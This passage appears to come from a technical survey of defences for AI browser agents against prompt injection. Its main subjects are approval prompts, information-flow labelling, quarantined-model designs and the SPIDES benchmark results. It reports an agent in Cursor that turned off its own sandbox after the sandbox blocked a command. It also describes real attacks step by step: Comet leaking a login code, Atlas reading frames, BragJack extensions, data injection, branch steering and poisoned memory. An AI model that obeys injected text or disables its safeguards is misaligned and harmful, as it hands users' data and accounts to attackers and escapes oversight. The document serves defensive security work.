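If one prompt in 1,000 comes from an attack, $m$ could be anywhere from 0 to 100% and the overall approval rate could still be 93%. To measure $m$, a developer would have to plant harmful requests and count how many of them users approve. But if users approve without reading, they will approve harmful requests as often as legitimate ones, and at Claude Code's 93% approval rate the prompts would stop only about 7% of attacks.

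Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can read the commands they approve. Anthropic decided not to rely on approval prompts in Claude Cowork because office workers cannot be expected to judge a line of code. Browser actions are easier to judge in one respect, since most people understand what it means to send an email or buy headphones. But users can judge a request only if the prompt describes what the agent is about to do.

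The prompt "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the user of the headphone agent little information. A better one would show the stranger's address and the order history in the message, next to the user's original request to compare headphones. The harness should take the address and message from the action it is about to execute, because an agent that has obeyed an injection may describe the action misleadingly. Lan and colleagues give the example of a request presented as "connectivity verification", which most users could not tell from a genuine technical check. The harness must also execute exactly what it showed, even if the page changes while the user is reading.

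The timing of the prompt matters too. *ceLLMate* prompts the user before the agent has read any hostile page, so an attacker cannot influence the question, but the user approves only general permissions, such as posting comments. Chrome prompts the user just before a payment or message, when the details are known. For sensitive sites, Chromium's code records the user's approval of an origin and doesn't prompt again. This avoids repeated prompts, but a user who lets the agent check a bank balance has also let it return to the bank later in the task, even if an injected instruction sends it there.

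Google treats the user's chance to refuse an action as part of Chrome's security boundary. It offers up to $20,000 for attacks that breach this boundary. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), these include stealing data "without an effective opportunity for user approval". How much protection this gives depends on what "effective" means. A user who has clicked through 50 similar prompts that day can refuse the next one, but probably won't.

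Every prompt also stops the task until someone answers. If comparing headphones takes 30 actions and the user has to approve each one, the agent saves them almost no effort. In an unattended pipeline there may be nobody to answer, so the harness has to treat the prompt as refused, as Chromium's code does when it has no way to reach the user. The operator then has to accept that some tasks will fail or change the rules to allow more actions without approval.

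Builders can reduce permission prompts by letting the agent act freely where it can do little harm. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that restricted its network access and file writes, permission prompts fell by 84%. A later feature, auto mode, approves safer actions automatically and catches about 83% of overeager ones before they run.

Experienced users of Claude Code also rely less on approval prompts. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Stepping in only when something looks wrong suits programming, where people can often undo a bad change. It is riskier in a browser, where the user may be looking at another tab and a single request can leak a password.

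## Tracking what untrusted content has influenced

*ceLLMate* treats two identical requests alike, even if the user's instruction led to one and a stranger's review led to the other. Information-flow control can distinguish them because it labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps those labels attached as the data moves through the agent. The harness then decides whether to allow an action based on the labels of everything that may have influenced it. This works even if neither the model nor a filter detects the attack.

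### Labels for influence and for readers

An integrity label records whether someone untrusted may have influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies both to AI agents. When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

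In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email, from an outsider, contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. The model may well follow it, but the harness blocks the agent from sending anything to an outside address because the model's context now contains an untrusted email.

The harness can't determine which words in the context shaped the model's next step, so it has to treat all of them as influences. Once the context contains a single untrusted sentence, everything the agent does afterwards must also be labelled untrusted. A practical system therefore keeps untrusted text out of the context for as long as it can.

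### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as a variable, $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model replies "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary before showing the reply to the user. An instruction in the email can corrupt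 the summary, but it can't make the privileged model do anything.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that leaks text to the privileged model ruins it. Google DeepMind later found another flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there even though the plan hasn't changed.

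DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels that track where data came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables came from which others. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A rule for the email tool requires a trusted recipient or the user's approval. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules for every tool. The rules also have to cover what happens to refused requests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker who can see a refused request and its contents may learn private data from it.

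CaMeL suits tools that always do the same thing, such as one that sends email. In a browser, what a click does depends on the page, and a planner without access to the page can't identify what there is to click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a complete program in advance, with a branch for every situation it might meet. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on a standard test with fixed tools. The agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on a benchmark of desktop tasks.

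It is easier to let the planner see the page with the untrusted parts blanked out. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called UCM, which replaces each review, comment or advertisement with a labelled placeholder. If the agent needs something from a review, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a short list. None of these can carry an instruction to visit an attacker's site. On ten websites that the researchers built, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. They could not do tasks that needed free text from a hidden element, such as naming a project's main contributors, unless the user approved the text.

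### How SPIDES labels and hides a page

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, combines masking with labels that the harness tracks throughout the task. The user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites label the elements of their pages in the HTML. One attribute marks an element as trusted or untrusted, and another lists the origins that may receive its contents. An unlabelled element inherits the labels of the nearest labelled element that contains it, or counts as trusted and public if there is none. Everything on an origin outside the user's list counts as untrusted and public, regardless of how it is labelled.

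The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, made up of an integrity value $I_{ctx}$ and a set of permitted readers $R_{ctx}$. At the start, the context contains only the user's request and is trusted and public. Each time the agent looks at a page, the harness replaces some parts with variables such as [var_2]. It hides a part with integrity $I$ and readers $R$ if

$$(I_{ctx}=\text{Trusted}\ \land\ I=\text{Untrusted})\ \lor\ R_{ctx}\not\subseteq R$$

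It hides anything that would make the context's label stricter, which means strangers' text while the context is trusted, and private data while the context is open to readers who aren't permitted to see that data.

The agent can either inspect a variable or send it to a quarantined model. The quarantined model's answer becomes another variable, which the agent can show to the user without reading it. Inspecting a variable reveals its contents to the agent and permanently tightens the context's label. Once the agent has inspected one public review, the harness stops hiding the others, because they can't make the label any stricter.

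### Which policy each action must meet

SPIDES has two policies. The trusted-action policy holds if there is no untrusted information in the context or in the input to the proposed action. The permitted-flow policy holds if the receiving origin $o$ may read everything that could be in the data sent, that is, if

$$o\in R_{arg}\cap R_{ctx}$$

where $R_{arg}$ is the set of readers permitted for all the variables in the action's input. If an action fails the policy that applies to it, the harness asks the user.

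| Browser action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the page, waiting, switching tabs | None |
| Clicking, navigating, pressing a key or submitting a form on a trusted origin | Trusted action |
| The same actions on an untrusted origin | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Filling in a field or choosing an option without submitting, on any origin | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Running arbitrary code in the page | Always blocked |

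The harness can't predict what a click will do, so it treats every click on a trusted site as one that may use the user's account. SPIDES assumes that the user has no accounts on other sites, so a click there can do no more than send data.

SPIDES lets an agent with a trusted context send private data anywhere, because no attacker can have influenced its decision. It therefore doesn't protect the user from the model's mistakes. For example, the harness allows an agent that has read nothing untrusted to type a card number into a form on the wrong trusted site.

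### The headphone review under SPIDES

Suppose the shop and the webmail provider are both on the user's list and label their pages correctly. The agent sees the headphones' names, prices and specifications, but the stranger's review appears only as a variable. If the specifications are enough for the comparison, the agent never reads the instruction.

If the user asks what reviewers think, the agent can have the quarantined model summarise the reviews. The injected instruction may take over that model, but the model has no tools and can't reach the order history. It can still write a misleading summary, which the agent passes on to the user. SPIDES therefore prevents theft of the order history, but a malicious review can still bias the recommendation.

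The agent may instead inspect the review and obey it. Its context is then untrusted, so its click on the order history fails the trusted-action policy, and the harness asks the user. The harness asks again when the agent opens the webmail site, starts a message, fills it in and presses send. Filling in the message isn't a permitted flow either, because only the user and the shop may read the order history.

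The protection interrupts the user even when all the reviews are honest. After inspecting one, the agent needs approval just to open the page for the second pair of headphones. Similarly, once the agent has read the hotel's email about a booking, every reply requires approval, whether or not it contains a passport number. If it does, the approval step gives the user a chance to notice.

### False facts instead of instructions

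In data injection, an attacker misleads an agent without giving it an instruction, by supplying a false fact that the agent acts on. *SPA* (2026), a study of agents that work across many requests, gives the example of a bank transfer in which every step is what the user wanted but the account number is the attacker's. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out that the usual separation of instructions from data doesn't help, because the attack exploits the lack of separation between trusted and untrusted data.

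Masking hides the attacker's text, but the agent may still need an answer derived from it. Nikolić and colleagues found an attack on their own system that exploits this. A user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent goes down the list and asks the quarantined model about each one, "Is this project name dotfiles?" An attacker has planted a project whose text makes the model falsely answer "true". That one word contains no instruction, but it makes the agent stop there and invite Marko to the wrong project.

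A plan written in advance has the same weakness, which Foerster and colleagues exploited with an attack they call branch steering. Most browsing plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The quarantined model misidentified it as a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan and clicked through to the attacker's site.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), the attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner, so separation barely helped. Both agents read the screen with a small 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. The researchers' own system, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, operations and values each branch may use, and enforces these limits with a modified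 version of *ceLLMate*'s proxy. No attack succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of the other planner's performance on harmless tasks. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the action broke the limits in force, so it provides little evidence about the risk from limits that are too loose.

SPIDES handles a false fact the same way it handles an instruction. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy whichever pair reviewers say works with an old phone. The agent has to inspect the reviews to choose, which makes its context untrusted, so the harness asks the user before the agent places the order.

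### The test on MicroNet

Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with other defences on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 interlinked websites with 470 pages. They labelled the pages themselves and put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list. The test set has 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require data to cross between origins, and 56 attacks. Fifty attacks inject instructions and six inject false data. Half of all the attacks target private data, and the rest are meant to trigger actions in the user's name. They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5).

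The test assumes that an injected instruction always succeeds once the main model has read it. Whenever one reached the model, the researchers replaced the model's response with a fixed series of actions that carried out the attack. They couldn't do this for the six attacks that used false data, because it isn't clear in advance which response would serve the attacker, so the models gave their own responses.

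Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to hold agents to the same-origin policy. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from, carries those labels over to whatever the agent writes, and asks the user before data go to a different origin. On SOPBench, the team's own test, it eliminated every violation and slowed the browser by 2 to 6%.

The table gives the range across the five models, in percent. Some of the totals are calculated from the published breakdowns.

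| Defence | Instruction attacks that succeeded | Data attacks that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0–97.6 | 40.0–80.0 | 57.5–95.7 | 58.2–91.1 |
| SOPGuard | 54.8–77.2 | 30.0–50.0 | 53.2–73.2 | 58.2–93.2 |
| UCM | 0 | 43.3–63.3 | 4.6–6.8 | 42.9–67.5 |
| SPIDES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.1–86.1 |

SOPGuard did badly because it checks only whether data moves from one origin to another. In one attack, a direct message on a social network instructed the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both were on the same site, so SOPGuard never prompted for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In a harmless task, the agent had to find a product on a deals site and look it up on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard prompted for approval 33 times, at least once in every run. SPIDES prompted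 nine times, in four of the 25 runs.

UCM's overall figure looks better than it should because only six of the 56 attacks used false data. If half had, between 22 and 32% of all attacks would have succeeded. The researchers also tried a version of UCM that never shows the main model the quarantined model's answers. It let no attack through either, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model, partly because the agent couldn't act on information hidden from it.

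SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points with three of the models. With Claude Opus 5.5 it raised completion from 58.2 to 67.1%. The provider's safety classifiers had been blocking login details and phishing messages, and SPIDES hid many of these from the main model. An average run cost $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

SPIDES asked for 1.84 approvals per completed task, while SOPGuard asked for only 0.22 because it checked for much less. The researchers also tested the other defences with enough added approval requests to give them the same guarantees as SPIDES. In that comparison, with a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with every model.

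### What the guarantee rests on

The 0% follows from the design, so its value in practice depends on whether the assumptions hold outside MicroNet.

Sites have to label their content correctly. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. But SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted, so if a shop adds a question-and-answer box and forgets to label it, strangers can write directly into the agent's context. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately mislabelled one element in UCM, attack success rose from 0 to 6%, compared with 17% with no defence. It stayed that low only because the model ignored most of the attacks, and one such mistake would be enough for the attacker assumed in the SPIDES test to succeed.

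Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. But site builders also leave many buttons unlabelled, so the precedent is not encouraging. Software could supply the missing labels, with some errors. Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer them from a page's structure, with all the text removed. Its errors included missed untrusted elements, which made up 8.5% of the results on GitLab, 5.8% on Booking.com and none on Reddit.

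*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) presents a system that works down from the top of the page and labels each element before reading its contents, so a heading such as "Reviews" marks everything below it as untrusted. In a sample of more than 90,000 paths through pages on over 1,500 popular sites, about 0.1% had no such cue before the untrusted text and could not be handled safely in another way. The system cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, which is a large reduction but not a guarantee of safety.

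SPIDES also depends on the user's list of trusted sites being correct. If the user leaves out a small shop where they have an account, SPIDES treats the account's data as public and a click on "buy" as only sending data. An attacker could then trigger a purchase with a saved card, and the harness might not ask the user first. If the user adds a dishonest site, its operator can label an attack as trusted. Zverev and colleagues suggest starting from a public database of reputable sites, which would help more with large shops than with small ones.

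The guarantee holds only if the browser and the harness are intact. The labels are part of the page, so an attacker who can run a script on a trusted site can rewrite them. The researchers rely on the browser's sandbox and the sites' own defences to stop such attacks. They also had to modify Playwright, which merges neighbouring elements when it outlines a page and could have given untrusted text the label of the trusted text beside it. Such custom code needs careful review, since one bug can undo the guarantee.

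SPIDES also assumes that filling in a field has no effect until the agent submits it. In the attack on the recovery email address, the permitted-flow policy let the agent type the address into the public profile because both belonged to the same origin. Only the click on "Save changes" required approval. A shared document that saves every keystroke has no such click, so the address would become public as the agent typed it.

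The weakest assumption is probably that users judge every request correctly. In the test, simulated users approved every request in harmless tasks and refused every request that came from an attack, but real users tire of prompts. The headphone attack would require the user to approve at least five requests. A user who approved each one 93% of the time, the rate among Claude Code's users, would let the whole attack through about 70% of the time if each decision were independent.

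False data are harder still for a person to catch. A prompt to approve an order for headphones looks the same whether the reviews behind it are honest or not. To simulate the user, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether the attacker's data had influenced the action, and gave it the information it needed to answer, which a shopper wouldn't have. The harness could help by showing which review the decision was based on, but the shopper would still have to work out whether that review was true.

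Finally, SPIDES covers only agents that read a text outline of the page. An agent that works from screenshots would still see the hidden review. UCM blanks out untrusted elements before the browser draws the page, which lets its agent use screenshots, and SPIDES could probably do the same. It would then also have to label whatever the agent reads from the screenshot, including text inside images, which has no HTML element of its own.

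## Which layer should catch which attack

Every layer is useless against some attacks. A virtual machine doesn't stop the model from following instructions planted in a review, and a filter for injected text can't protect against a memory bug in the renderer. For each attack, a builder needs to know which layer to rely on and which other layer could still stop the attack if the first fails.

In the table, the first catch is the layer to rely on most, even if another layer runs before it.

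| Attack | First catch | Backup | Layers that can't detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit | Renderer sandbox of a fully patched browser | Virtual machine around the browser | Input filter, model resistance, output checks |
| Malicious download | Disposable virtual machine with no other files in it | Scan of the file before the agent reads it | Page filter, same-origin policy |
| Injected page text | Output check on the action it asks for | Input filter and model resistance | Renderer sandbox, site isolation, virtual machine |
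| Injected image | Output check on the action it asks for | Screenshot classifier and model resistance | Text filter, labels on HTML elements |
| Data sent in a web address | Check of the whole address before it loads | Domain allowlist in a proxy outside the browser | Same-origin policy, check of the final answer |
| Private data posted publicly on the same site | Rule on what each request does | User confirmation that displays the post | Domain allowlist, origin sets, same-origin policy |
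| Leak through an embedded frame | Removal of frames from unrelated origins | Check on where data came from before the agent types it | Same-origin policy, site isolation |
| False facts | Labels that show a stranger's text influenced the action | User who checks the fact elsewhere | Injection classifier, alignment critic, all isolation |
| Request to an internal network | Block on internal IP addresses, outside the browser | Passwords on the internal systems | Renderer sandbox, check of the site's name |
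| Poisoned memory | Memory that excludes or labels untrusted text | Output check against the current request | Filter on the current page, fresh browser profile |
| Malicious extension | Agent profile with no other extensions | Confirmation drawn by the browser itself | Input filter, model resistance, label tracking |

### The rule behind the table

The main defence against an attack should be the layer where the attack is hardest to disguise, and the backup should use different evidence. The stranger who writes the headphone review can phrase the instruction in endless ways, and no filter will recognise them all. But the theft works only if the agent opens the order history and sends it somewhere, and rewording the instruction can't hide those actions. The table therefore lists the output check first, although the filter runs earlier. The filter is a good backup because it examines the text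 instead of the action. Two filters that examine the same text are a weaker combination, since wording that gets past one may get past the other.

In other attacks, the network address or the origin is hard to disguise. A request to an internal system has to go to an internal IP address, whatever name the attacker uses, and an advertisement keeps the same origin no matter what it displays.

Researchers at the security company LayerX used wording alone to attack AI browsers, according to The Insider's *Исследователи заставили ИИ-браузеры поверить, что реальные правила на них не действуют*. They built a puzzle page on which the right answer to 2 + 2 was 5. Once an agent had accepted the game's false rules, the last step was to copy data from a field that led to the test victim's code repository. All six products tested, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome, handed over login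 credentials. A puzzle doesn't look like an attack, but no puzzle requires credentials from a private repository, so it would be much easier for a check to flag that action than for the model to recognise the trick. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity did not respond and Anthropic's patch did not work.

The agent must also be unable to turn off the layer that first catches an attack. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an attack by Forever Security on the programming tool Cursor, in which a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time,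 but a boundary that the model has a tool to remove still depends on the model's own resistance to attack.

### The less obvious rows

Isolation is the first defence against a browser exploit, but it isn't enough on its own. An attacker who has taken over a renderer can forge the messages that carry page content to the agent, and so inject instructions without finding a second bug to escape the sandbox. Output checks can't detect the exploit, but they can still stop what the agent does next.

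The table lists a virtual machine as the defence for downloads because the browser's own rules about local files are easy to break. Forever Security tested five programming tools with built-in browsers, and in three of them one local HTML file could read the rest of the disk. Two of the three, Claude Desktop and VS Code, confined the page to its project folder but did not apply this limit to background scripts that the page could start. The third, Codex, had no such limit. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user had already agreed to trust the folder. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. Browser agents that open their own downloads face the same danger, but a file opened in an empty virtual machine has nothing else to read.

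Images need their own row because the filter and the model may work from different versions of a page. In *Poisoned Typeface*, Paz describes a page whose HTML contained harmless fan fiction. A custom font displayed the same characters as instructions that, if followed, would give an attacker control of the reader's computer. Eleven assistants that read only the HTML told the user that the page was safe. Their makers, apart from Microsoft, called the problem out of scope. The attack targeted the human reader, but an agent that works from screenshots would be exposed in the same way if its filter scanned only the HTML.

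Layers that check only where data is sent can't catch an attack that posts private data on the same site. The clearest real case, involving a programming agent, is in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), where Elad Meged of Novee Security describes submitting a tidy bug report to Anthropic's code repository. The agent took commands from the report, got them approved because they looked safe, and posted the output on the same thread, where Meged could read it. Anthropic fixed each variant he reported, yet in the last round he still recovered secrets without any connection to a server of his own. According to Meged, each check was correct on its own terms, but nobody had checked the combination. A rule for this row therefore has to depend on both what the agent has read and what it is about to post.

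False facts are the hardest attack to catch. A critic that checks actions against the user's request will approve an order based on a false review, because the order matches the request. The only remaining evidence is that the fact came from a third party, so labels that record where content came from should be the first defence. If the agent only repeats the false fact in its answer, there is no action to block, and the user has to check the fact.

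### The headphone review with every layer on

Suppose the agent runs in an up-to-date browser inside its own virtual machine, with no other extensions. Network rules allow only the shop and the webmail provider. The user asks the agent to compare two pairs of headphones, including what reviewers think of them.

The agent opens the first product page. Isolation doesn't block the review, because it is only text on an approved site. The sanitiser removes hidden text and unrelated frames but keeps the review, because it is visible and belongs to the shop's own origin. The classifier will probably flag it. If it doesn't, the harness still hides the review behind a placeholder until the agent asks to read it. The agent asks because the user wants to know what reviewers think, and the harness marks everything the agent does from then on as influenced by a stranger.

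The model most likely ignores the instruction and finishes the comparison. If it follows the instruction, it first tries to click on the order history. The origin check allows this because the agent may click on the shop's site. But the policy for this task covers only product pages and reviews, so the harness refuses the request for past orders. If the policy is too loose to block the click, the harness asks the user to approve it, because the agent has read untrusted text.

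Suppose the user approves that as well. The agent then has the order history and tries to open webmail, an origin the task doesn't include. If the gating function wrongly allows it, the alignment critic should reject the action because comparing headphones involves no email. The last check is a prompt that shows the user the stranger's address and the past orders before the agent sends anything.

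The theft succeeds only if the classifier, the model, the task policy, the gating function and the critic all fail and the user approves several strange requests. A review that merely promotes one brand has to get past only the classifier and the model.

### The same review with one layer off

Without isolation, the attack would no longer need the webmail account, because the agent could send the order history to the stranger's own server by loading an address that contains it. The check on whole addresses should still block that. Losing the sandbox and the virtual machine doesn't help someone who can only post text, but it greatly helps anyone who has a hostile advertisement on the same page and a working exploit.

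Switching off the input filter exposes every visiting model to the attacker's instruction, instead of only those whose filter missed it. An attacker who wants the order history must still get past the fixed rules. One who only wants to change the recommendation gains much more, because the model is then the only remaining defence.

If the model has no resistance to injected instructions, it follows them whenever the filter misses the attack. It still can't read old orders or open the mailbox, but it will follow instructions in the review about what to recommend, and it will keep proposing forbidden steps. If the harness asks the user to approve those steps, the attacker gets many chances at a careless approval.

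Turning off the output checks helps the stranger more than turning off any other layer. Label tracking also loses most of its value, since a label stops nothing unless a check acts on it. The remaining defences are the filter and the model, which both judge the same text. In the adaptive tests by Chen and colleagues, which used no filter, revised injections succeeded on most tasks against the five weakest models, achieving goals such as sending a message.

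Without label tracking, the other checks still block the theft, but the stranger gains an advantage in tasks where the harmful action resembles the requested one. If the user had asked the agent to buy whichever pair reviewers prefer, the harness would still require approval before paying, but nothing would show that the choice rested on a stranger's claim.

A small change in the request can weaken several layers at once. Suppose the user adds "and email the result to my sister". Webmail is now part of the task, so the policy has to allow sending and the critic has to accept an email. An attacker then only has to get the agent to change the recipient or add the order history to the message. A general permission to send mail would allow both. Fixing the sister's address in advance would prevent the first change, and forbidding order data in email would prevent the second.

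### Comet: a summary that could act

In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Perplexity's Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. The attack starts with a Reddit comment that hides instructions behind a spoiler tag. When a user opens the thread and clicks Comet's button to summarise the page, the agent goes to the user's Perplexity account, copies the email address and requests a one-time login code. It then reads the code in the user's Gmail and posts the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything after the first click.

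Comet lacked several layers. According to Chaikin and Sahib, it passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request. They recommend checking each action independently against that request and prompting the user before sensitive actions, either of which could have interrupted the attack. The same-origin policy was in place but didn't help, because the agent acted as the user on every site. A one-time code normally proves that the person logging in also controls the mailbox, but it gave no protection here because the agent controlled both the login and the mailbox.

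A domain allowlist would have done little, since the whole attack used sites that people have good reason to allow. The best first defence was a fixed rule that an agent that is asked for a summary may read the page and do nothing else. This rule doesn't depend on recognising the comment, and the user loses nothing by it.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and made a first fix, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked. After publication, Brave found that this fix had not fully stopped this kind of attack and reported it again. Brave had a commercial interest in the story, but it published the steps so others could judge them.

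### Atlas: text taken from a frame

The University of Washington study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrates an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. A user asks for a summary of a page that contains a frame from another site. The agent follows injected instructions to include the other site's content and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself. The attack worked in both directions. A hostile page took text from the frame inside it, and a hostile frame took text from the page around it. The second is more worrying because modern sites seldom put private information in frames that strangers can embed, while advertisements routinely appear inside private pages.

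Atlas let the agent read frames from other origins and type one site's data into another site's form. The browser enforced the same-origin policy only against scripts. The leak could have included passwords as well as page text, since Atlas in its logged-in state and Claude for Chrome both read passwords that the screen displays as dots.

Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini gave their agents the same dangerous combination of access and action. In the tests, the model protected them. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner told each agent to do what the page said, Atlas complied and the other three refused. The researchers did not try to write a sophisticated injection, so a better one might have worked. They were most concerned about Claude for Chrome because it can run its own scripts inside another site's frame, where a successful injection could do more than fill in a form.

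OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave thoughtful replies, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied by the time of publication. The researchers were right to report the access itself, though OpenAI's position makes sense if the injection is the flaw. The harness can check the frame's origin every time, whereas the wording of an injection is the easiest part for an attacker to change.

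### BragJack: commands from an extension

*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes a different kind of attack, Weizman's BragJack, which starts after the user has installed a malicious extension. The extension needs only permission to change pages and network requests, which ad blockers routinely have, according to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*.

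Each browser lets certain web pages controlled by the vendor send commands to its agent. The extension puts its own code into one of those pages and sends the agent a complete prompt. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) describes the attack on each product. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and take screenshots, and potentially reach the camera and microphone. Comet trusted a Perplexity test site that had weaker protection than the main one. Weizman used that site to make the agent open a mailbox, summarise the messages and send the summary to an address he had chosen. In Edge, he exploited the moment when the agent switched between its thinking and acting modes.

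Several of these products probably had input filters and model resistance, but these defences had no untrusted content to check. The prompt went straight into the channel that carries commands, so the model never received it as untrusted content (Ankura, 2026). Label tracking would have failed for the same reason, since it assumes that the user's request is genuine. The browser lacked a reliable way to tell the vendor's own code from code that an extension had added.

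An extension that can change every page can already read any email the user opens, so some of this harm is possible without an agent. BragJack added abilities that extensions normally lack, such as reading local files in Chrome or having an agent work through a mailbox by itself. The attack also requires a malicious extension to be installed, which is plausible. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with about 1.6 million installations, after researchers found a dormant data collector in it, The Hacker News reported.

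The vendors accepted these reports. Google fixed Chrome in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Ankura says all the flaws now have patches. According to Clubic, Google and Perplexity paid rewards of $7,000 each, Microsoft paid $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. Weizman knew of no real attacks.

These fixes close only particular routes, so the defence listed in the table is a separate profile without other extensions. But the agent then also loses the user's ad blocker, which would have removed some hostile frames.

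User confirmation is a reasonable backup if the user has left it on. The Hacker News describes another flaw that let an extension forge a task for Claude for Chrome. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, but in the "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately. The confirmation prompt also has to appear somewhere extensions can't alter. In another attack, reported by CyberScoop, researchers removed the labels that Claude's interface puts around sensitive information, then got Claude to send files to an outside server.

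### Poisoned memory

In the Comet and Atlas attacks, the hostile text was on the page while the agent worked. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory doesn't need to have text on the page. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested two open-source agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. The attacker in their tests could add text to the agent's stored history or plan, but couldn't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code.

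Ordinary injections from a public web page worked at first. After the researchers marked outside content as data and added safety rules to the prompt, the agents rejected most simple injections. Neither defence helped much against text injected into memory, because the agents treated their own history and plans as trustworthy. These memory attacks succeeded up to three times as often as comparable attacks through prompts.

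Agent-E plans a task before carrying it out, and its planner usually rejected stored steps that had nothing to do with the request, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search. The researchers got round this with a chain of plausible steps. The chain went from the recipe to finding restaurants that serve the dish, then to looking up the user's address to find the nearest one, and finally to sending the address to the attacker's site. Linking the steps raised the success rate for stealing private data by 17.7%. Attacks on questions of opinion succeeded even more often, at a rate of 94.7%, probably because a slanted opinion doesn't contradict anything the agent can check.

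The planner failed because it judged whether each step seemed to follow from the one before. A rule that compares the final request with the user's task, and refuses to send an address to an unknown site, would be a better backup than reviewing the plan again because it wouldn't depend on how well the steps fit together.

The study edited memory directly, so the attack may be harder in practice than it looks. Patlan and colleagues list realistic ways to gain that access, including unprotected files on the user's computer, a careless cloud service and a compromised extension. An earlier injection can also write to memory by itself. Some of the same researchers had shown this on ElizaOS, a financial agent, where a planted instruction stayed in shared history and redirected other users' cryptocurrency payments.

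Poisoning doesn't require an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet could combine facts from pages it had visited on different sites. They suggest that an agent might visit a fake bank page, recognise it as fake, and weeks later give its user the phone number from that page because it has lost track of the source. A phone number contains no instruction for an injection classifier to flag. To prevent this, the harness has to store each fact with its source, or store no facts from untrusted pages.

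### A crawler and an assistant

Where to start depends on what an attacker could gain, so a builder can't work it out from the table alone. The following might be a sensible order of work for each of two systems: a crawler that has no accounts and collects prices from thousands of shops, and an assistant that can use its owner's webmail and saved payment card.

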